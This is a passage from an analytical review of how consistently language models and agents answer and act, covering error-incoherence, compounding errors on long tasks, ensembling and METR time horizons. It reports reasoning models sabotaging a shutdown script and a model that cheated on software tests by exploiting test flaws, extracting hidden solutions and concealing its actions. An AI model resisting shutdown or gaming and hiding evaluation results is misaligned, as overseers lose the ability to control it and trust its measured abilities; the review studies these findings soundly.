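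They also argue that the failures aren't just noise, because noise would be spread evenly across topics. Pass rates were lowest for religion and personal freedom, where people disagree, and highest for life and species. However, the final set contained only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species. Eight ladders are too few to support a general claim about which values are contested.

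### Clear questions with 20 answers each

Besides indifference, Graham and colleagues identify ambiguity as an innocent cause of varied answers. A model may interpret an unclear question differently from one attempt to the next. Their example is an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which reasoning models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that this resistance, which looked like self-preservation, largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task.

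Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions that should have only one sensible reading and that give a model little reason to be indifferent. Some are about basic values, such as whether it is okay to keep the cash from a lost wallet and mail the wallet back. Others ask for advice where a bad answer could be dangerous, or ask what the model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. Models could answer in their own words, and a model that called a question unclear every time was counted as having a consistent position on it.

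The researchers collected 20 answers to each question from each model. Claude Opus 4.8 then read all 20 together and sorted them into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. If p is the share of answers in each group, the score is the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p log p

The score, H, is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It is 0 when all the answers are compatible, about 0.20 when 19 agree and one contradicts them, and about 0.69 when they split evenly between two positions. The effective number of positions is e^H, which is 2 for the even split.

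The 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models scored 0.06 nats on average, or about 1.06 positions per question. Each model took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions and contradicted itself at least once on the rest, roughly 10 to 50 questions. Most of these contradictions must have been rare or confined to few questions, since a model would average 0.06 nats by giving a single dissenting answer on about 30% of the questions, or by splitting evenly on about 9%.

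A smaller test varied the wording of 20 factual questions. The researchers asked each one neutrally and with two irrelevant additions, such as a threat or the offer of a tip. On at least 17 of the questions, each of the 16 models kept to one position across all 60 answers. Positions were much more stable than in the forced choices, perhaps because the models could explain themselves and the questions had clearer answers.

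The judge also ignores differences that other methods would count. As a check, Graham and colleagues had software group the answers by similarity of meaning. Across all the models they tested, the software produced an average of 6.3 groups per question, compared with the judge's 1.5. Hägele and colleagues measured the spread of open-ended answers in a similar way, so much of the variation they found could also be between answers that don't contradict each other.

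### Size, training and the limits of the test

The 16 models include nano, mini and full versions of both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and several generations of Claude. Graham and colleagues plot a score for each model but draw no conclusion about size or generation. The test isn't well suited to finding a trend in either, because most scores are close to zero and leave little room for improvement.

Training can greatly affect consistency even when a model's size stays the same. The researchers also tested versions of GPT-4.1 given extra training on narrow and mostly bad examples. One version, trained to write insecure code, scored 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 positions per question. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. It also lost 16 percentage points on a school mathematics test, so some of the damage could be a general loss of ability. However, other versions became less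 consistent without any such loss. In versions trained on politically slanted economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data brought consistency back to normal.

The low scores for the ordinary models are subject to a selection effect. Graham and colleagues chose questions on which a model *should* be consistent, and they acknowledge that these overlap with what developers train models to answer in a fixed way. A model may be consistent about drunk driving because its training covered it, and much less consistent about a dilemma that nobody anticipated. The scores also measure only consistency, so a model that recommended driving after four beers every time would get a perfect score.

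All of the main results rely on one judge, which sorted a set of artificial answers perfectly. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly agreed with it, but both judges come from Anthropic, as do six of the 16 models. When the main judge saw the same answers in a different order, its verdict on whether they contained one position or several stayed the same 92% of the time. That is consistent enough to separate the ordinary models from the damaged ones, but small differences between two ordinary models in the share of single-position questions may not mean much. Twenty answers can also miss rare contradictions. If a model contradicts its usual position on 1% of attempts, there is about an 82% chance that it won't do so in any of the 20.

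Thirteen of the 16 models answered with reasoning disabled or had no separate reasoning mode, and the other three used low effort. The scores therefore don't show how consistent the newest models are in the settings people use for demanding work. Graham and colleagues also didn't vary the difficulty of the questions. Their results show that current models rarely contradict themselves when a question is short, clear and familiar, but not how quickly models become less consistent as questions get harder, or whether this happens more slowly in larger models.

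## Long chains of reasoning and action

A model can answer a question about drunk driving in a few sentences, but repairing a large program may take it dozens of actions, and a mistake in any of them can affect everything that follows. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues report that the longer models reason or act, the larger the erratic share of their errors, and they call this their most robust finding. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were current in mid-2025.

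They again grouped the GPQA questions by reasoning length, this time using each model's own average. For every model, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning, although the slope varied between model families. But models also reason longer on harder questions, so either length or difficulty could explain the trend.

The researchers also asked the commercial models safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The multiple-choice results show the same trend, but Hägele and colleagues left out question sets with no noticeable trend, so we can't tell from these plots how common the trend is. They did plot every set of open-ended questions, and with few exceptions, the answers differed more in meaning when the reasoning was longer.

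### Failures on programming tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model works on each problem through a command line, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour, and unit tests then check its changes. Hägele and colleagues ran each model on the whole set 30 times.

A test can only pass or fail, so its error is easy to split. If it passes in a fraction q of the runs:

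error = 1 − q

bias² = (1 − q)²

variance = q × (1 − q)

Dividing the variance by the error leaves q, so a single test's error-incoherence is its pass rate. A test that fails in all 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that passes in 24 of them has 0.8. For a group of tasks, error-incoherence is roughly the average pass rate of the tests, weighted by how often each one failed.

Error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. It started highest in o4-mini but rose gradually, and it started lowest in o3-mini and rose most steeply. The average error on the tests also rose, so higher accuracy can't explain the trend. On longer tasks, more of the failures were on tests that the model sometimes passed.

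The limits on messages and time complicate this a little, because the researchers scored any run that reached either limit as though the model had changed nothing. A model that finishes a repair in half of its runs and runs out of messages in the other half will look erratic, even if it was taking the right approach every time. This probably happens more often on long tasks. Long tasks are also likely to be harder, so difficulty remains a possible explanation here too.

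### Long and short attempts at the same task

To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They split a model's attempts at each GPQA question by the median reasoning length, put the longer attempts in one group and the shorter ones in another, and then measured each group. On SWE-bench Verified, they split the runs for each task by the median number of actions.

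Both groups contain the same questions, so neither can be harder. Error-incoherence was still much higher in the longer group on both benchmarks, while accuracy barely differed.

The similar accuracy makes this result easier to interpret. When answers are single letters, as they were for Qwen3, the total error depends only on how many are wrong, so if two groups of answers are equally accurate, the one with higher error-incoherence must be more scattered. Suppose a model faces two questions. In its short attempts, it always gets the first one right and always gives the same wrong answer to the second. In its long attempts, it gets each question right half the time and otherwise picks one particular wrong option. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but the Brier version of error-incoherence is 0 for the short attempts and 0.5 for the long ones.

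This is better evidence than the sorted questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic answers, because the attempts weren't assigned their lengths at random. A model might reason for longer on one attempt because it has made a mistake or can't decide between two options, and either could also make its answer less predictable. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are compatible with other conclusions. Its point that a long chain of reasoning can justify more of the options than a short one also applies to this comparison.

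When agents use tools, failures can make a run longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used a scientific simulator to answer questions, and its accuracy was 50% to 54% when it took 5 to 11 steps. Only one of the 11 runs that took 20 steps or more was correct. The long runs consisted largely of failed simulations and repeated readings of the wrong section of the manual. Some of those questions were probably harder as well, but the model took the extra steps mostly because it had run into trouble.

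### How small errors add up

Hägele and colleagues did not test why length has this effect. They suggest that variance accumulates over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. Even small error rates compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

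Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s. If p is the accuracy per step, the length is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, the achievable task length H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 steps at 99.9%. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore makes the achievable task about ten times as long.

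Accumulating slips explain why long tasks fail more often, but not why their failures should be more erratic by Hägele and colleagues' measure, error-incoherence. If a task has a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the success rate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, error-incoherence would be about 0.90 for a 10-step task and 0.37 for a 100-step task, so it would fall as tasks get longer.

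The same problem arises when errors are measured by size. Suppose each step adds independent random noise with a variance of 1 and a constant error of 0.1 in the same direction. After 100 steps, the noise has a variance of 100. The constant error has shifted the average by 10, so bias² is also 100. After 400 steps, the variance is 400 but bias² is 1,600. Variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas bias² grows with its square. Variance can dominate long runs only if the constant error is tiny or gets corrected along the way.

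The accumulation argument therefore works only if something also makes some runs go much worse than others. One possibility is that a mistake makes further mistakes more likely. A run with an early mistake would then keep getting worse, while a run that happens to avoid early mistakes might finish without any.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. In the main experiment, the models gave the new total without reasoning first.

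All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models except the smallest in each family, which have 4 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models then kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains did not appear to shrink as models grew. But even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

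Accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if it followed from the model's previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline was not just earlier mistakes carrying over into later totals. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, some deliberately wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100.

With a history free of errors, accuracy on turn 100 was still below the starting level, which suggests that the length of a conversation lowers accuracy by itself. Larger models lost less accuracy, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But every model, including the largest, made more mistakes as the researchers put more errors in the history. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a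 record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which may be why size alone didn't remove the effect.

Reasoning before each answer stopped earlier errors from making later ones more likely, at least in Qwen3 models trained to reason. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers noticed that these models didn't refer back to their previous answers in their reasoning. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step was not enough to remove the effect. Deleting older turns from the conversation helped, but this only works when the task doesn't depend on them.

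Reasoning also let models do far more in a single reply. Without it, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Hägele and colleagues found their effect of length in reasoning models, so this kind of self-conditioning can't fully explain it. Self-conditioning may still occur in less artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that mistaken steps are hard to identify objectively in such tasks.

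Later work also suggests that reasoning offers only partial protection. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) showed models a problem together with an earlier wrong answer to it. Performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, although Gemini could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. The models often repeated the wrong answer they had seen. In further tests on small open-weight models, performance fell as the number of repeated mistakes in the conversation grew from one to five.

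This complicates the split between systematic and erratic error. A model may make a mistake on one attempt and not on the next, so the error is variance across fresh attempts. Once the mistake is in the conversation, though, the model may repeat it every time someone asks again. Nam and colleagues describe the familiar experience of a model that keeps proposing the same failed bug fix until the user opens a new session, where it quickly finds a different fix.

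*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. It models the error rate as a baseline plus an amount that grows with the number of steps already taken. If the error rate climbs steadily from 1% to 2% over 100 steps, for example, the chance of finishing without a mistake is about 22%, compared with 37% at a constant 1%.

### Longer tasks in 2026

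Newer models still do worse on longer tasks in several tests. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where models operate a computer across several applications, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that took under 45 minutes. No model shown completed more than 10% of tasks that took 137 to 163 minutes.

*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event has to trigger the next. GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.1 working through Anthropic's coding tool, each scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-step scenes as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool. The size of the drop therefore depends on the software around a model as well as on the model.

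Other results are more encouraging. *Odysseys* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on long web-browsing tasks and found that raising the limit from 100 to 200 steps increased the share it completed perfectly from under half to 76.5%. Its efficiency score barely changed, so the later steps were still useful. Many of the apparent failures at 100 steps were tasks the model hadn't finished when it reached the limit.

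The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used Qwen3 models in the same size range as Sinha and colleagues, but asked them only to add 1 to a counter that they wrote down and read back at every step. These models kept the counter accurate where Sinha and colleagues' models had failed to keep a running total. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model carry out MD5, a procedure that turns data into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones, and presents its result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors.

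These results mostly measure success, so they don't show whether the newer models' failures are more erratic on long tasks than on short ones. They do suggest that length causes less trouble when a model keeps a written record and each step is easy.

### Larger reasoning budgets

If long reasoning itself made answers erratic, telling a model to reason for longer should make them more erratic. Hägele and colleagues varied the models' reasoning budgets, which are developer-provided settings for how long a model reasons, on GPQA. The budgets ranged from low to high for the OpenAI models and from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.

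Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts. I think this suggests that unusually long reasoning is mainly a sign that an attempt is going badly, not the cause of erratic answers. Hägele and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, in which inserting the word "Wait" to prolong a model's reasoning made its output more variable. However, forcing a model to reconsider is rather different from allowing it to reason for longer.

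Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget may help because the model has more chances to find and correct its mistakes. They looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" relative to the length of its reasoning. This frequency had no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU, more frequent use was associated with *higher* error-incoherence. These results don't support their explanation, though counting one word is a crude way to detect self-correction.

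Extra reasoning also can't supply information that a model doesn't have. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gave models choices from partway through long projects, before later work had revealed the evidence for the right choice. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models reasoned longest about the choices they most often got wrong, so reasoning length is still a reasonable sign of difficulty in these newer models.

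### Combining several attempts

Ensembling reduces erratic error much more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 32 and treated each average as a single answer. To measure bias and variance, they compared ten such averages that had no answers in common.

Variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, as statistical theory predicts for independent answers, and bias stayed the same. The table uses invented starting values to show the effect on error-incoherence.

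| Answers averaged | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.309 | 0.03 |

Averaging 32 answers removes nearly all of the variance but only about half of the error. The remaining errors are those the model makes consistently, so more averaging won't reduce them.

Voting can be very effective on long tasks if it happens at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) broke a task into small steps and sampled answers to each one until one answer led by a set number of votes. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For example, suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time and each step has only one possible wrong answer. To have a 90% chance of finishing without a mistake, it needs a lead of 5 votes for a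 thousand steps and 8 for a million.

Sinha and colleagues had much less success with voting. They had a Gemma 3 model vote several times on each turn of the running-total task, using about as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would. Voting helped only marginally, far less than reasoning did. Voting works when the most common answer to a step is right, but a model that has to give the total without any working may often make the same mistake in several votes.

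Ensembling is harder to apply when actions have lasting effects. A programming agent can try ten repairs in ten copies of the code and let its user keep one, but an agent answering a customer can't send ten emails and then keep only one. As Hägele and colleagues point out, people usually can't undo the effects of a model's actions.

There may be few such actions, however. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions that made only two changes outside the agent's own workspace, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. A developer could have the model choose its next action several times before carrying it out, but only for actions that are hard to undo.

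But all of those votes would start from the same history. If the agent had confused two people's names an hour earlier, it might pick the wrong recipient every time. Most runs might avoid that confusion, but within this run it acts like bias, and voting on the final step can't remove it.

Someone would have to find the original mistake, and current models are poor at that. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify where a run had gone wrong. On software engineering runs, the two open-weight models found the exact place less than 20% of the time, and the task got harder as runs got longer. The models were much better at judging whether a run contained an error at all. Knowing that it did would be enough to justify starting again, provided the agent hasn't done anything it can't undo.

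## Repeated runs across model generations

Hägele and colleagues tested models that were current in mid-2025. Developers have since released several generations of models that can complete much longer tasks. They might fail less erratically at the limit of their abilities, or just as erratically on harder tasks. To find out, researchers would need to run the same agent on the same task several times, but most agent benchmarks report only one run.

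### Fifteen models, five runs per task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as web research and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent acts as a customer service representative. Rabanser and colleagues left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

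They ran every task five times and calculated a score they call outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

The score equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate and p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail result. A higher score means less spread in the results, whether the agent mostly succeeds or mostly fails. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

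Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years. Outcome consistency remained low across all the models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on it. Calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its success rate, improved noticeably. Rabanser and colleagues also combined several measures into an overall reliability score, which rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers' summary of the first version of their paper, reported a similar gap between accuracy and reliability over 18 months. The researchers later corrected a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so consistency figures quoted from old copies may be wrong.

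If accuracy rises while consistency stays the same, a larger share of the remaining error must be erratic. The table shows this with invented numbers, using the pass-or-fail version of error-incoherence.

| | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Newer model | 80% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

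The newer model's results vary exactly as much as the older one's, but their average is much better. If consistency really stayed flat, the erratic share of error rose from one generation to the next, for the same reason that it rose with size in some of the exam results.

The models may have kept becoming more dependable even though their consistency stayed flat. As with the exam questions, results vary most on tasks that a model solves about half the time. A model's consistency therefore falls on tasks it is starting to solve and rises on tasks it is mastering, and the two changes can cancel. They can't keep cancelling as accuracy approaches 100%, because the lowest possible outcome consistency rises from 0 at 50% accuracy to 0.64 at 90%, however the failures are distributed.

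The same effect may also explain why the study found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. But a small model that fails the same tasks every time would also score high on consistency.

The test settings may also have hidden some progress. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes most of the randomness in choosing tokens. They ran reasoning models at the default settings because those models don't let users change the temperature. The newer models in the comparison are probably more often reasoning models, so this randomness probably affected their results more.

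### Succeeding every time

Some studies report two success rates for repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k. Suppose an agent solves every task in a set 80% of the time. With five attempts, its pass@5 is almost 100% but its pass^5 is 33%. If it instead solved 80% of the tasks every time and the rest never, both rates would be 80%. The gap between the two rates therefore shows how much of the failure is erratic.

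Rabanser and colleagues maintain a dashboard of their results, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Its April 2026 version showed a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Pass@k is more relevant to someone who can check the output and try again, while a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised should care more about pass^k.

### The 50% and 80% horizons

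A much larger collection of repeated runs comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities mainly on software tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human. It then runs each model on each task several times (about eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*) and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% success rate.

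The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons does not necessarily measure erratic failure, though it can seem to. A model looks very unreliable if it succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks but 80% of the time only on tasks under half an hour.

To judge whether a gap is large, one needs something to compare it with. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple baseline. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

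P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. To find the 80% horizon, set the left side to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × h

As a quick check, an agent that gets through one stretch of work 80% of the time gets through three such stretches about half the time, because 0.8³ = 0.512. So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The same arithmetic describes errors that accumulate step by step, but here it is applied to minutes instead of steps.

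METR's estimates for two Anthropic models show a wider gap.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer suite) | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | At most 19% | At least 5 h 9 min |

Both models failed at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict from their 50% horizons. The gap appears narrower for the later model, but the comparison is too rough to show progress. METR changed the tasks between the two estimates. When it re-estimated 14 earlier models on the newer suite, their horizons shifted somewhat, though generally within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). Those margins are about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for Opus 4.5, according to a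 January note by METR (2026) on the limitations of time horizons. The note's author did not know whether that model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

There is also no sign that the gap was closing among older models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, reported 80% horizons that were 17% to 25% as long as 50% horizons. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so both grew at nearly the same rate. Newer models were more reliable on tasks of any given length, but the curve of success rate against task length kept roughly the same shape as it shifted toward longer tasks.

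### Why the gap does not isolate erratic error

A horizon curve averages over different tasks as well as over repeated runs. For example, two models could both have an 80% success rate on ten tasks that each take a human half an hour. One solves eight of the tasks every time and never solves the other two, while the other solves each task in 80% of its runs. Their curves could be identical at every other length too, but all of the first model's error is systematic, while the second model's error-incoherence is 0.8.

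The gap between the horizons therefore partly reflects how well the time humans need for a task predicts its difficulty for a model. If many half-hour tasks contain something a model can't do, its success rate will drop below 80% at short task lengths even if it never behaves erratically.

Differences between tasks can also widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose a model has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Averaging the two curves gives a 50% horizon of about 3 hours and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes. The 80% horizon is then 22% of the 50% horizon, instead of the 32% that a single constant failure rate would give.

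Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, whose extra parameter k determines whether the risk of failure falls (k below 1) or rises (k above 1) during a task. The estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, which corresponds to an 80% horizon about 15% as long as the 50% one. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant rate and accepted that the risk of failure probably declines during a task. He also noted that k had changed little as models improved.

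*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the horizon curve can't support that conclusion. When the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon on METR's type of curve, a mixture of tasks with different failure rates, each constant during the task, could have produced exactly the same curve. When the ratio is below a quarter, a risk that falls or rises during a task would also fit. Both Anthropic models in the table are below a quarter.

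The 80% horizon also depends on how task difficulty is modeled. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. This separates a model's success rate on a *typical* half-hour task from its average success rate across all half-hour tasks, which METR's curve treats as the same. Switching between the two changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

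Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If a model succeeds on about 80% of tasks throughout that range, a tiny change in its results could move its 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. Opus 4.5's estimated 80% horizon of 27 minutes is at the upper end of this range.

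### What METR's repeated runs show

Nguyen and Fithian examined the runs of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. If a model's chance of success depended only on the length of a task, and its runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been unanimous (all successes or all failures), but 83% were. Much of what looks like a 50% chance in the curve is therefore a mixture of tasks that a model nearly always solves and tasks that it nearly always fails.

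Estimates based on success in several runs support the same conclusion. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría, another researcher, estimated the task length at which models have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs. The ordinary 50% horizon was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. If every task had the same constant failure rate per minute, it would be four times as long, because succeeding in four runs at a task would be as likely as succeeding once at a task four times as long. If models always solved a task or always failed it, the two lengths would be equal.

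Zhao did a similar calculation for two runs, and it allows a rough estimate of error-incoherence at the edge of a model's ability. At the 50% horizon, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time if every task were a coin flip. They would both succeed 50% of the time if half the tasks were always solved and the others never. For a curve of METR's type with slope β, Zhao's model gives

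P(both runs succeed) = 1 / (1 + 2^(β/k))

Here k describes a single task, after allowing for differences between tasks, so it can differ from Hamilton's k for the whole curve. Zhao's median estimate of 1/k for the ten frontier models in METR's newer data is 0.516. With Zhao's illustrative value of β = 0.8, both runs succeed about 43% of the time. The variance is 0.50 − 0.43 = 0.07 and the error is 0.50, so error-incoherence is about 0.14, compared with 0.50 if every task had a 50% chance of success.

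This suggests that when a frontier model fails half of the tasks at a given length, most of the failures come from tasks it fails repeatedly. However, the estimate assumes that runs on the same task are independent. If something else makes runs agree, such as a fault in the testing infrastructure, the true share of erratic failures would be higher. Zhao found no clear sign of this among runs launched together, but the test was too weak to detect a moderate effect.

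A pass-or-fail score also can't show whether repeated failures resemble each other. If a model fails a programming task eight times out of eight, all of its error counts as bias, even if each failure is different. The model may lack a skill that the task requires and go wrong in a different place each time.

Zhao's results also include the best available comparison of weaker and stronger models. Across all 20 models in the newer data, the median of 1/k was 0.66, so the horizon for succeeding in both of two attempts is about 1.6 times shorter than the ordinary one, compared with 1.4 times for the frontier models. Using the same slope, error-incoherence at the 50% horizon would be about 0.18 for the median model and 0.14 for the median frontier model.

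Zhao declines to interpret this trend because most of METR's tasks are well within a frontier model's reach and well beyond a weak model's, and that difference alone could affect the estimates. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates more than the difference between the groups does. The median of 1/k across models was 0.78 on tasks that METR had timed with human workers and 0.98 on tasks whose times it had only estimated.

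Zhao used the same estimates to test whether the risk of failure rises during a task, as it would if mistakes led to more mistakes. Zhao found no evidence that the risk falls. The runs from the five frontier models in METR's older data favored a rising risk, but in the newer data this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with human timings. Even a clear rise could mean either that mistakes lead to more mistakes or that difficulty grows faster than human time. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing models on shortened versions of the same task.

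### When cheating counts as failure

All of these calculations require knowing whether a run succeeded. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that this was unclear for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct harness, the software that lets a model take actions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited flaws in the testing setup, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal its actions.

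The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

Discarding the runs also discards data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. R&D World gives the resulting margin of error as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of what the model can do.

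Some of the failures behind the 11.3-hour figure may have been very consistent, so the figure alone doesn't show that the model becomes erratic on tasks longer than a working day. Suppose a model looks for the hidden solution whenever a task seems too hard, and finds it in all eight runs. METR's usual rule counts all eight as failures, so the model's error-incoherence is 0. If it cheats in four runs and solves the task honestly in the other four, its error-incoherence is 0.5. If cheating counts as success, the model has made no errors in either case.

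The published horizons don't show how often the same task led to cheating in every run. But finding a hidden solution and then concealing the discovery takes several steps toward one goal, so it hardly seems incoherent in the everyday sense. More capable models may also be better at it. If cheating increases from one generation to the next, failures could become less erratic even as the model becomes harder to trust.

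### Hard tasks do not stay hard

The 2025 experiments took their difficult questions from GPQA and their long programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The strongest models now solve nearly all of both. A commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's report on that model, noted that Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. The commenter had assumed that scores would level off well below 100% and wasn't sure that 93.9% was possible.

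At that level, failures amount to only about 30 of the 500 problems. Some of these may come from faulty tests that reject correct repairs, and a strong model would fail such tests every time. Repeating the original experiment on the newest models would therefore measure the benchmark's defects along with the models' mistakes. The benchmark's longest tasks would also no longer be at the limit of what the models can do.

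Difficulty labels chosen by people have a similar problem, because the same label can cover tasks that one model almost always fails and another sometimes solves. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, some models had higher outcome consistency on the harder of GAIA's three levels, probably because they failed those tasks nearly every time. Other models became less consistent as the level rose. A comparison across generations at a fixed level therefore mixes near-certain failures with borderline tasks.

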